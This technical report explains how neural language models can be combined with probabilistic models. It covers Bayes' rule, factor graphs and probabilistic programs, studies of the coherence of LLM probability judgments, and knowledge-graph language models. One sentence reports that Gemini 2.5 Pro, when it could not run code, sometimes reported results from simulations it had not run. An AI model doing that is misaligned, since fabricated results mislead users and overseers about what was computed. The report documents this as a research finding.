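# Combining neural language models with probabilistic models to make better use of world knowledge

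## Language models, probabilistic models and why to combine them

In this report, a hybrid system is a neural language model joined to a separate probabilistic model. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. A probabilistic model is an explicit probability distribution over named variables that describe a situation, such as whether a patient has a disease and whether a test came back positive. The language model provides world knowledge, meaning what it has learned about things, events and their usual relations, as opposed to grammar or style. The probabilistic model combines evidence in a way that keeps the answers consistent with one another.

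### Predicting the next word

Given the words so far, a language model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a good model gives "blue" a fair probability and "refrigerator" almost none. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, by the chain rule:

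P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar reads "given". Jurafsky and Martin work this through with a very simple predictor, which looks back only one word and takes its numbers from counts in 9,332 queries to a Berkeley restaurant guide. "I want English food" comes out at 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The 0.0011 is the probability of "English" after "want". "Chinese" in the same place has 0.0065, about six times as much, so even this crude model holds a scrap of knowledge about what people in Berkeley like to eat. Neural models replace the counts with a computation over a long stretch of preceding text, but the chain rule applies to them unchanged.

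The standard score for such predictions is perplexity. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a text it has not seen, with the Nth root taken so that texts of different lengths compare fairly:

perplexity = P(w₁, …, w_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a language has only the words red, green and blue, and the test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, because it treats three words as equally likely at each step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, for a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.89. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is the average of the negative natural logs of the probabilities given to the words that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is 1.10 for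 the first model and 0.64 for the second.

Perplexity has recently become a public measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use it to compare their models, and published OpenAI's own figures on a held-out sample of its code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Perplexity itself therefore fell by roughly 2% a year before the bend and 14% a year after it.

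Perplexity averages over every word, though, so a gain in style or programming idiom counts the same as a gain in factual knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better results on a task, although the two usually go together. Raschka likewise finds that the OpenAI curve tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well. These findings do not show whether a model's answers to related factual questions are consistent with each other.

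### Facts in the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions. Training adjusts them a little at a time, so that the word that came next in the training text becomes more probable. If many documents give Canberra as the capital of Australia, the adjustments raise the probability of "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". This is what people mean when they say the weights store a fact. A suitable prompt makes the model produce the right word, but the weights contain no labelled entry for Australia that a user could look up.

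*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) was the first paper to test how far the facts stored in a language model's weights could rival a conventional database. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) then studied how many facts the weights can hold and whether a fact learned in one wording can be retrieved with another. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar et al., 2022) lists studies showing that models do not always recall facts consistently across paraphrases, across languages or when handling negation. It also cites evidence that some apparent recall was guesswork based on names that hinted at the answer.

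Those studies tested models far weaker than today's, so their failure rates are out of date, but the reason for concern still applies. Next-word training rewards each prediction separately and does not directly penalize a model for completing two related sentences in ways that cannot both be true.

### Probabilistic models and Bayes' rule

A probabilistic model starts from a list of variables and their possible values. Its joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values, and these probabilities sum to 1. Take a condition that 1% of people have, and a test that detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 9% of healthy people. There are two variables, condition and test result, and so four combinations:

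| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| Does not have it | 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891 | 0.9009 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.0981 | 0.9019 | 1 |

Before any test, the probability that a person has the condition is 0.01. This is the prior. Conditioning means updating on evidence: once the test is positive, only the "positive" column remains possible, and dividing each entry by the column total makes the column sum to 1 again. The result is the posterior. Written as a formula, the operation is Bayes' rule:

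P(condition | positive) = P(positive | condition) × P(condition) / P(positive) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

A person with a positive test therefore has about a 9% chance of having the condition. The denominator, 0.0981, comes from marginalization, which means summing over every value of an unobserved variable, here the condition. A variable that can be inferred but not observed directly is called a latent variable.

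*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three figures for a mammogram and restates them as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have breast cancer.

The posterior depends heavily on the prior in this example. A positive result is ten times as likely with the condition as without it (0.90 against 0.09), so it multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99. If the prevalence were 10%, the same result would give a posterior of 53%. The posterior can serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. A second positive result moves the odds to 100:99, or about 50%, if the two tests' errors are independent. If some harmless trait causes a positive result every time, repeating the test adds nothing, and a model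 that assumes independence will be overconfident.

This calculation takes three numbers, and a system can have all three and still combine them wrongly, as people do. Physicians who estimated the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram gave answers from 1% to 90%, according to an article by Gigerenzer for the Association for Psychological Science. Feufel and colleagues asked 577 medical students a question of the same form: if 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, and a red one is poisonous with probability 20% and any other with probability 5%, how likely is a poisonous mushroom to be red? The answer is 50%, because out of 100 mushrooms, 4 red ones and 4 others are poisonous. About a third of the students got it right. When a question gave counts, 68% of answers were correct, but that question was about choir members, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Researchers have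 measured errors of this kind in language models too.

### Strings of words and states of the world

A language model is itself a probabilistic model, but it assigns probabilities to strings of words. "She has the condition" and "She is ill with it" mean the same thing, but they are different strings, each with its own probability. A long true sentence usually has a lower probability than a short false one, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The probability of "yes" as the answer to a yes-or-no question is closer to a degree of belief, but it can still change with how the question is phrased.

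The table above lists states of the world instead, so a doctor would use the same cell however they worded the question. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) describes the contrast as one between attaching a probability to a phrasing and attaching it to a proposition. Its example is Andrea, which is a man's name in Italian and a woman's name almost everywhere else, so a belief tied to the string goes wrong where a belief tied to a particular person does not.

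A distribution over states also makes probabilities coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. Soru gives the example of a vision system that assigns a probability of 0.9 to an object being a cup and 0.6 to it being a container. No joint distribution can produce both numbers, because the object is a container in every state where it is a cup.

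Coherent probabilities are not necessarily calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true, so about 80% of the statements a well-calibrated system holds with 80% confidence are correct. In the test example, someone who assumes a prevalence of 10% and applies Bayes' rule correctly will tell each person with a positive test that the chance of having the condition is 53%. This estimate is coherent but badly calibrated, because only 9% of those people have the condition. Calibration is not enough on its own either. A doctor who ignores the test and tells all 1,000 women that their chance of cancer is 1% is perfectly calibrated, since 10 of them have it, but the estimate doesn't help any of them.

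### What each kind of model lacks

A probabilistic model covers only the variables its builders foresaw. The model in the table has no variable for sample swaps, so it cannot use a remark that the laboratory may have swapped two samples. A doctor would see at once that this remark matters, and a language model can respond to it too, because its training text includes sentences about laboratory mix-ups. Adding a variable for swapped samples would fix this case, but many other unforeseen cases would remain.

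Language models, by contrast, can say something relevant about almost anything, but nothing in their design guarantees that the probabilities they give will be consistent with one another. Soru compares both kinds of model, along with knowledge graphs, which store facts as entity-relation-entity triples. Bayesian networks, a common kind of probabilistic model, get full marks for calibrated uncertainty but none for learning from ordinary text. Large neural models get full marks for learning from text, but Soru rates their calibration "partial" and their logical deduction "unreliable".

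Soru goes further and conjectures that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence unless knowledge takes the form of propositions with coherent probabilities. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test this experimentally. According to the paper, a language model would refute the conjecture if, working alone, it kept its probabilities coherent under paraphrase and translation and combined them correctly across all the cases a statement covers. Even if the conjecture is too strong, the case for a hybrid depends on how far current models fall short of that standard.

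### Three forms of probabilistic model

A full table of the joint distribution soon becomes too large to write out as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no variables already have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Each of the forms below builds the joint distribution from smaller pieces instead.

A Bayesian network is a graph with an arrow into each variable from its "parents", the variables on which it directly depends. Each variable carries a table of its probabilities given its parents, and, as the textbook section *Belief Networks* sets out, the joint distribution is the product of these tables:

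P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The medical test is a network with one arrow, from condition to result. If each of twenty yes-or-no variables has at most two parents, 80 numbers are enough to describe their joint distribution, instead of about a million, but every missing arrow is an assumption. When the test is repeated, the network has an arrow from the condition to each test and none between the tests. This encodes the assumption that the results are independent given the condition, which made the repeat test so informative.

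A factor graph drops the arrows. It multiplies scores on small groups of variables, and the scores need not be probabilities. The *Tutorial on Factor Graph and Belief Propagation* gives a function of five variables as an example:

g(x₁, …, x₅) = f_A(x₁) f_B(x₂) f_C(x₁, x₂, x₃) f_D(x₃, x₄) f_E(x₃, x₅)

Dividing by the sum over all combinations turns such a product into a probability distribution. Suppose that two claims, A and B, contradict each other. A has a score of 3 for true and 1 for false, and B has 2 for true and 1 for false, so on their own they would be 75% and 67% probable. A further factor multiplies the product by 0.1 when both are true. The four products are then 0.6 (both true), 3 (only A), 2 (only B) and 1 (neither), which sum to 6.6, so the probabilities fall to 55% for A and 39% for B. This form doesn't require deciding which claim causes the other, so it suits statements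 that merely support or contradict one another.

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and that one can run conditional on observations. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, describe a language called Church in which the basic random choice is a weighted coin flip. In simplified notation, the medical test is:

```
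condition = flip(0.01)
result    = flip(0.90) if condition else flip(0.09)
given result is positive, return condition
```

The simplest way to run this is guess-and-check, which executes the program many times, discards the runs with a negative result, and counts how often the condition is true in the rest. Of 1,000 runs, about 98 remain, and about 9 of those have the condition. Guess-and-check is correct in principle, but it discards most runs when the evidence is rare, so practical systems also use other inference algorithms. Programs can also be open-ended. In Goodman and colleagues' model of tug-of-war matches, for example, players have a fixed strength and are sometimes lazy, and the programmer doesn't have to specify the number of players or matches in advance. They show in the chapter that such a language can express any distribution that a computer can calculate, and they propose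 it as a theory of human concepts, the "probabilistic language of thought".

### Where the two can meet

Researchers have combined language models with probabilistic models, or with explicit stores of facts, at three points: during training, while the model predicts a word, and when it answers a question.

Joining in word prediction changes the next-word distribution itself. The system introduces a latent variable z, for example which stored fact the next word should express, and marginalizes over it:

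P(next word | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next word | z, text)

*Barack's Wife Hillary* (Logan et al., 2019) presents a model of this type that selects relevant facts from a knowledge graph and copies them into the text. The model can therefore produce a name that never occurred in its training data. Its output is still a distribution over words, so perplexity is the natural score for such systems, but a lower perplexity may have little to do with better reasoning.

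When the two are combined at question time, the language model turns a question into variables, probabilities or a whole probabilistic program, and a separate algorithm does the conditioning. For the patient with a positive test, the language model would supply the three numbers and the algorithm would return 9%. The arithmetic is then correct, and any error comes from the inputs. If the language model supplied a prevalence of 10%, the algorithm would return 53%, and that answer would look just as certain. But a person can read the inputs and correct them.

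To combine the two kinds of model during training, developers use a probabilistic model to compute the correct posteriors for many example problems, then adjust the language model's weights until its answers come close to them. Only the language model runs afterwards, so the method takes little compute to use and can be applied to questions for which nobody has written a probabilistic model. However, its answers are not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule, because the network imitates the rule without executing it. Soru interprets existing work as showing that models trained this way learn Bayesian inference only approximately.

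## How coherently language models reason from what they know unaided

A hybrid system is worth building only if it reasons better than its language model would alone. To find out how well the model does alone, researchers first have to get probabilities from it, and different methods can give different numbers for the same claim. They can then check whether the probabilities of related claims are consistent with each other and with the facts.

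### Reading a probability from a language model

The quickest way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim is to use the probabilities it computes for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher can ask the model whether the claim is true and take the probability of the answer "True". If the answer is a number, the researcher can average the most likely candidates, weighted by their probabilities. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) gives an example in which "95" has a probability of 80%, "90" has 18% and three other numbers share the rest, for an average of 94.

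The probability a model gives a claim as a string of words is a much worse guide to whether the claim is true. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a model can match next-word frequencies perfectly and still give a false sentence a high probability, because the sentence is a plausible continuation.

Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence, which works even when the developer does not release token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% correctly, with a gap of 9 points. The gap was 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. A human tester had the smallest gap.

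A model's written answers vary between attempts, so researchers often ask several times and take the mean. Freedman and Toni averaged five answers per claim. *BASIL* (2025) includes a variant that needs only one query, which asks the model how many times out of ten it would call the statement true. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct an error that all the answers share.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, turn the question round. They measure how probable the same claim is after a prompt that announces a factual statement, and again after one that announces a non-factual statement. The difference is the Contrastive Factual Evidence:

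evidence = log P(claim | "factual" prompt) − log P(claim | "non-factual" prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the log of the posterior odds is the evidence plus the log of the prior odds. Suppose the two log-probabilities, averaged over the claim's tokens, are −2.0 and −2.5. The evidence is their difference, 0.5, and if half of all claims are true, the posterior probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. Rare words or clumsy phrasing lower both log-probabilities, so their effect largely cancels.

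Srey and colleagues tried this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In English, the contrast scored a true statement above a false one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the probability of "True" relative to "False". Over all eight languages the two methods ranked statements about equally well (69% each), but the contrast was better calibrated, with an average gap of 12 points between confidence and accuracy instead of 21. Part of that advantage means little, because in Hindi and Thai the contrast ranked statements only a little better than chance and its scores bunched near 50%, which kept the gap small. The method also needs a prior for the share of false claims. When the researchers varied that share from 10% to 90% but kept the prior at half, the gap grew to about 40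 points at the extremes.

### Tests of coherence

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They took 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England in 2025 being rainy and being cold, and asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. Some combinations of the answers must equal zero:

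P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers summed to nearly zero on identities like the first, which has as many plus signs as minus signs, and to more than zero on identities like the second, which has one more plus. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that every judgment shifts towards 50%. Suppose the underlying beliefs are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, which satisfy the second identity. If each moves a sixth of the way to 0.5, they become 0.417, 0.25 and 0.583, and the identity gives 0.083 instead of zero. In the first identity the shifts cancel. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

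Freedman and Toni tested whether the probabilities that models give to claims respect simple logical relations between them. They used GPT-4o to write 517 claims with uncertain truth values, along with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each, and checked the results by hand. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Its general version, that their average IQ is the same or higher, must be more probable. GPT-4o rated the general version higher than the original claim in 74% of cases and the specific version lower in 66%, where guessing would score about 50%. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 10 points in 59% of pairs. GPT-4o mini did about as well, and five open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, mostly did worse. Asking the models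 to write out a chain of thought first made almost no difference to the average scores. The test counted ties as failures, which penalizes models that tend to give round numbers.

Both studies used models that are now old. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer ones for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each for a total of 1.10, and the winning ticket pays only 1. Incoherent probabilities always allow such a set of bets. Filbry and colleagues used questions about future events to test three rules: two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to 1, and an event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. They ran ten scenarios for each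 rule on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

When each question went into a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions went into one chat, the share fell to 3 in 30 for Gemini and 1 in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one chat to another.

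*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's answers should be consistent across separate chats, because separate prompts are separate measurements of one set of beliefs, and a bettor can place bets in as many chats as they like. Inconsistency between chats matters for hybrid systems in particular, since many of them call the language model separately for each probability. Using a single chat is not a complete remedy, because the model can keep its later answers consistent with a wrong first answer.

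### The case that prediction is already Bayesian

There is also a serious argument that language models do reason coherently. They can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, and Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this is implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the examples are evidence about a latent variable, the process that produced them, and the model predicts by averaging over the possible processes, weighting each by how probable the examples make it.

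Suppose a prompt contains "2 → 4" and then "3 →". The rule could be doubling or squaring. If doubling is three times as common in such texts, the best prediction is 75% for 6 and 25% for 9. Adding "5 → 25" to the prompt rules out doubling, so the best prediction becomes 100% for 9. A model trained to predict text from many sources has to approximate this calculation to predict well, even though nobody programmed it to apply Bayes' rule.

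In an exact Bayesian calculation, the order of interchangeable examples makes no difference, and this property is easy to check. For example, if a prompt lists the symbols 1, 1, 0, 1, a standard Bayesian rule that adds half a count to each symbol gives a probability of (3 + 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.70 that the next symbol is 1. The probability is the same for 0, 1, 1, 1. Language models often give different probabilities for the two orders.

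A related requirement, the martingale property, is that today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after the next observation. If it fails, a bettor can profit from the difference. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the largest guaranteed profit, as a share of the initial stake, as D / (1 + D), where D is the distance between the two predictions, so a distance of 0.1 allows a profit of about 9%. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated the property on synthetic data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The model's probabilities drifted in the early rounds even though it received no new evidence.

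Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these failures and examine how much error they add. They prove that the expected error of a prediction from one ordering is the error of the average prediction over all orderings plus a penalty, never negative, for using only one. In the example above, suppose one ordering gives 0.6 and another 0.8, where the right answer is 0.70. The average has no error, but on average a single ordering predicts the next symbol about 0.036 bits worse than the Bayesian rule. The title means that the Bayesian description can be accurate for the average over orderings and still wrong for any one of them.

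After 256 examples, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters came within 0.020 and 0.011 bits of the Bayesian prediction for two symbols, and within 0.039 and 0.022 bits for four. With few examples, their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian rule than to the raw frequencies. This is good evidence that in-context learning resembles Bayesian updating on simple sequences. But a user sees the prediction for only one ordering of the examples, and needs several runs to get the average over orderings. The test also used sequences of symbols with a known correct answer, so it doesn't show whether a model's beliefs about diseases or elections are consistent with each other.

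### Calculating with stated numbers

When a prompt contains every probability a problem needs, only arithmetic remains. Filbry and colleagues tested this case with invented worlds, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Each world has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and the probability of each result, and the model must compute the posterior over the classes as results come in.

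The five open models tested were Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Without a reasoning mode, which lets a model write out a long chain of thought before it answers, all five ended a run giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

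A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so this ability is not new, and a hybrid system that only does the arithmetic adds little to a current model that can run code.

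### From stated numbers to verbal evidence

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which is the marginalization rule: the probability of an event must equal its probability in each possible case, weighted by how probable that case is. In one example, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and past reports give clues as to which. In separate chats, Potash asked a model how likely the plant is to close, how likely it is that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and how likely closure would be in either case. The exact answers fit together:

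0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities, in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the average gap for all 90 cases and for two versions of the hardest group, in which a claim has several parts and is true only if every part is true.

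| Model | All cases | Several parts, numbers stated | Several parts, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

On simpler problems with all the numbers stated, such as the textile plant, no model's average gap exceeded 0.06. Every model was less coherent on the "words only" version, where the prompt contains phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". Still, the two best models were within about 2 percentage points over all cases, far better than results from 2024 and 2025 would suggest.

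Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from a consistent mismatch. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from variation between wordings, which averaging would reduce. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but they also had a mismatch that persisted across wordings, which averaging would not remove. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900, but more reasoning did not help. The gap is also a practical warning sign, because it can be computed without knowing the truth, and answers with a large gap had two to five times the error of answers with a small one.

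Coherence and accuracy diverged when the evidence was verbal. Direct answers were off by 0.09 log-odds on average when the prompt stated the numbers and by 0.69 when it did not. An error of 0.69 is like answering 67% when the truth is 50%. Potash notes that some of this error reflects the ambiguity of words like "usually", since the correct answers come from numbers that the prompt conveys only through such words.

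### Estimates from background knowledge

In Potash's test, the prompt supplies the evidence. A harder case is when the model has to draw on what it learned in training. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, one of whom has just performed surgery. The models estimated how likely that person was to be the doctor, and also what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In at least 99% of sessions they put the share for nurses at exactly 0%, which implies that the surgeon is certainly the doctor. Claude's answer nevertheless depended on which question came first. It answered 100% in all 210 sessions when it estimated the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when it judged the person first.

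*OpenEstimate*, a benchmark by Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), measures how good such knowledge is. It asks for 178 statistics from datasets on health, company finance and salaries, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The conditions are random combinations, so the answer is unlikely to be written down anywhere. Models have to give a probability distribution, which serves as a prior. The comparison is with an estimate from a few records drawn at random from the dataset. The results for OpenAI's o4-mini were:

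| Domain | Model alone beats 5 records | Model alone beats 30 records | Model plus 5 records beats 5 records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| Salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% |

The model's knowledge was about as informative as five records, and adding it to real data usually helped. How much it helps depends on calibration. Suppose a model's prior for an average weight is centered on 85 kg, individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, and five people average 95 kg. If the prior has a standard deviation of 9 kg, Bayes' rule counts it about as much as the five people, and the posterior mean is about 90 kg. If the model is overconfident and gives a standard deviation of 4 kg, the prior counts as much as 25 people and the posterior mean is under 87 kg, although the model has no more information than before.

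Renda and colleagues found such overconfidence on company finance, and all the models tended to overestimate. The models' stated uncertainty was a useful guide to their errors on health but not reliably on the other two subjects. Changing the prompt, temperature or amount of reasoning made little difference. The other models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Llama 3, all from 2024 or 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models know. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), for example, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 could put most pairs of AI systems in the right order of performance on a benchmark. Claude needed almost nothing beyond the systems' names. The models did worse on systems released after their training data ended, but still better than a guess from release dates.

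A model also has to keep its background knowledge consistent as evidence accumulates. Filbry and colleagues tested this with twenty questions, where a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. They compared the model's running beliefs with what Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how well each animal would fit each answer. Without reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But on the laboratory-style tasks in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), where language models chose which biochemical candidates to test next, none matched the best statistical method on average, with or without reasoning. The first batch of data overwrote most of the models' earlier beliefs, so their prior knowledge helped little.

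Applying Bayes' rule exactly to a model's own probabilities does not reliably improve its answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to update on evidence, and those that departed from Bayes' rule often did better on the final task than exact calculation. They take this as a sign that the models' underlying assumptions about the world were wrong, in which case exact calculation carries the error into the answer. Similarly, Potash found that combining a model's separate probabilities by the law of total probability gave a better answer than asking directly in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

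## Letting stored facts change the prediction of the next word

The facts in a language model's weights are hard to inspect or change. One alternative is to keep facts in a separate store and let them alter the probability of each next word. Most systems that do this date from 2016 to 2020, when language models were far weaker than today's, and are now part of the field's history. They still combine a language model and a probabilistic model most directly, because a single formula covers both.

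### Copying from a knowledge graph

AWD-LSTM, a strong language model from 2018, was trained on a sentence that described the video game Super Mario Land as a launch title for Nintendo's Game Boy. Given the start of that sentence, the model still gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than "Game Boy". *Barack's Wife Hillary* uses this failure to motivate the knowledge graph language model, which can look up such facts.

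The facts come from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph with entries such as (Super Mario Land, publisher, Nintendo). As the model works through a text, it keeps a local graph of the entities mentioned so far and the facts about them. It produces each word in five steps:

1. It selects a type: an ordinary word, a mention of a new entity, or a mention of an entity related to one already in the text.
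2. If the entity is new, it selects one from the whole knowledge graph.
3. If the entity is related, it selects a parent from the local graph, such as Super Mario Land, and then one of the parent's relations, such as publisher. These two lead to Nintendo.
4. It generates the word, either from its normal vocabulary or by copying from one of the entity's names.
5. It adds any new entity, with its facts, to the local graph.

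Each selection has its own probability distribution. A neural network turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers), and separate parts of this vector serve to predict words, parents and relations. Every relation has a vector too, and its probability depends on how well the two match:

P(relation r) = exp(v_r · h) / Σ_s exp(v_s · h)

Here v_r is the vector of relation r, h is the part of the text's vector that deals with relations, and the sum runs over all the parent's relations s. The researchers computed the entity and relation vectors in advance, so that the parent's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the right entity's vector. This gives the model usable vectors even for entities that never occurred in its training text.

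A word can arise in more than one way, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Take the word "1989" after "Super Mario Land came out in", with invented numbers. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to an ordinary word and 0.3 to a stored fact. As an ordinary word, "1989" has a probability of 0.01. On the other route, the model selects the release date with a probability of 0.8, and writes it as "1989" instead of the full date with a probability of 0.9:

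P("1989") = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.007 + 0.216 = 0.223

With ordinary words alone, the probability of "1989" would be 0.01. Once "1989" has appeared, Bayes' rule gives a 97% posterior probability (0.216 / 0.223) that it came from the stored fact.

The 0.8 in this calculation is the probability that the text will give the release date next. The model treats the 1989 release date as certain because the graph contains it. The probabilistic part of the system therefore represents uncertainty about what a writer will mention, but not uncertainty about the world.

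### Perplexity, recall and an edited fact

To learn these selections, the model needs text that marks which fact each word expresses. The researchers built such a dataset, Linked WikiText-2, from Wikipedia articles by combining links added by Wikipedia editors, software that recognizes entities and pronouns, and a search for dates and quantities. The training part has 600 articles and about 2 million tokens, of which roughly 10% belong to mentions of entities. The marking is imperfect. For example, "Game Boy" is marked both as the platform of Super Mario Land and as a product of Nintendo, although only the platform matters in the sentence.

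On held-out articles, the knowledge graph language model had a perplexity of 44.1, compared with 74.8 for AWD-LSTM. A variant that could copy entity names but didn't use the relations between entities had a perplexity of 76.1, so the improvement came from the relations.

The perplexity of 44.1 is an estimate, because nobody can compute the exact sum over routes for this model. Each mention changes the local graph and therefore every later selection, so the number of possible routes multiplies through an article. The researchers used a helper model to sample routes, divided the joint probability of the text and each route by the helper's probability for that route, and averaged the results. In the "1989" example, a helper that picks each route half the time gives either 0.007 / 0.5 = 0.014 or 0.216 / 0.5 = 0.432, which average to the correct 0.223. But perplexity depends on logarithms, and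 the average of the two logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.078. Too few samples therefore make a model look worse than it is. A helper that matched the posterior, picking the fact route about 97% of the time, would give 0.223 from every sample.

Logan, Gardner and Singh (2020), in *On Importance Sampling-Based Evaluation of Latent Language Models*, proved that such estimates are, on average, upper bounds on the true perplexity. When they re-measured the model, averaging the samples separately for each passage instead of over the whole corpus lowered the best estimate from 41.7 to 29.6. With a helper that could not see the upcoming words, the estimates were 71.9 and 86.8. None of the estimates had settled, even with many more samples than researchers usually draw. The advantage over AWD-LSTM is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

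A second test measured recall directly. The researchers wrote unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born on" and checked by hand whether the most probable next token was correct. They also tested the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on more than 8 million documents. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Fact to complete | GPT-2 small | Graph model, entity found automatically | Graph model, correct entity supplied |
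|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a nation | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Birthplace | 14 | 85 | 94 |
| Birth date | 8 | 61 | 65 |
| Spouse | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| State of a city | 62 | 4 | 9 |
| Author of a book | 0 | 25 | 61 |
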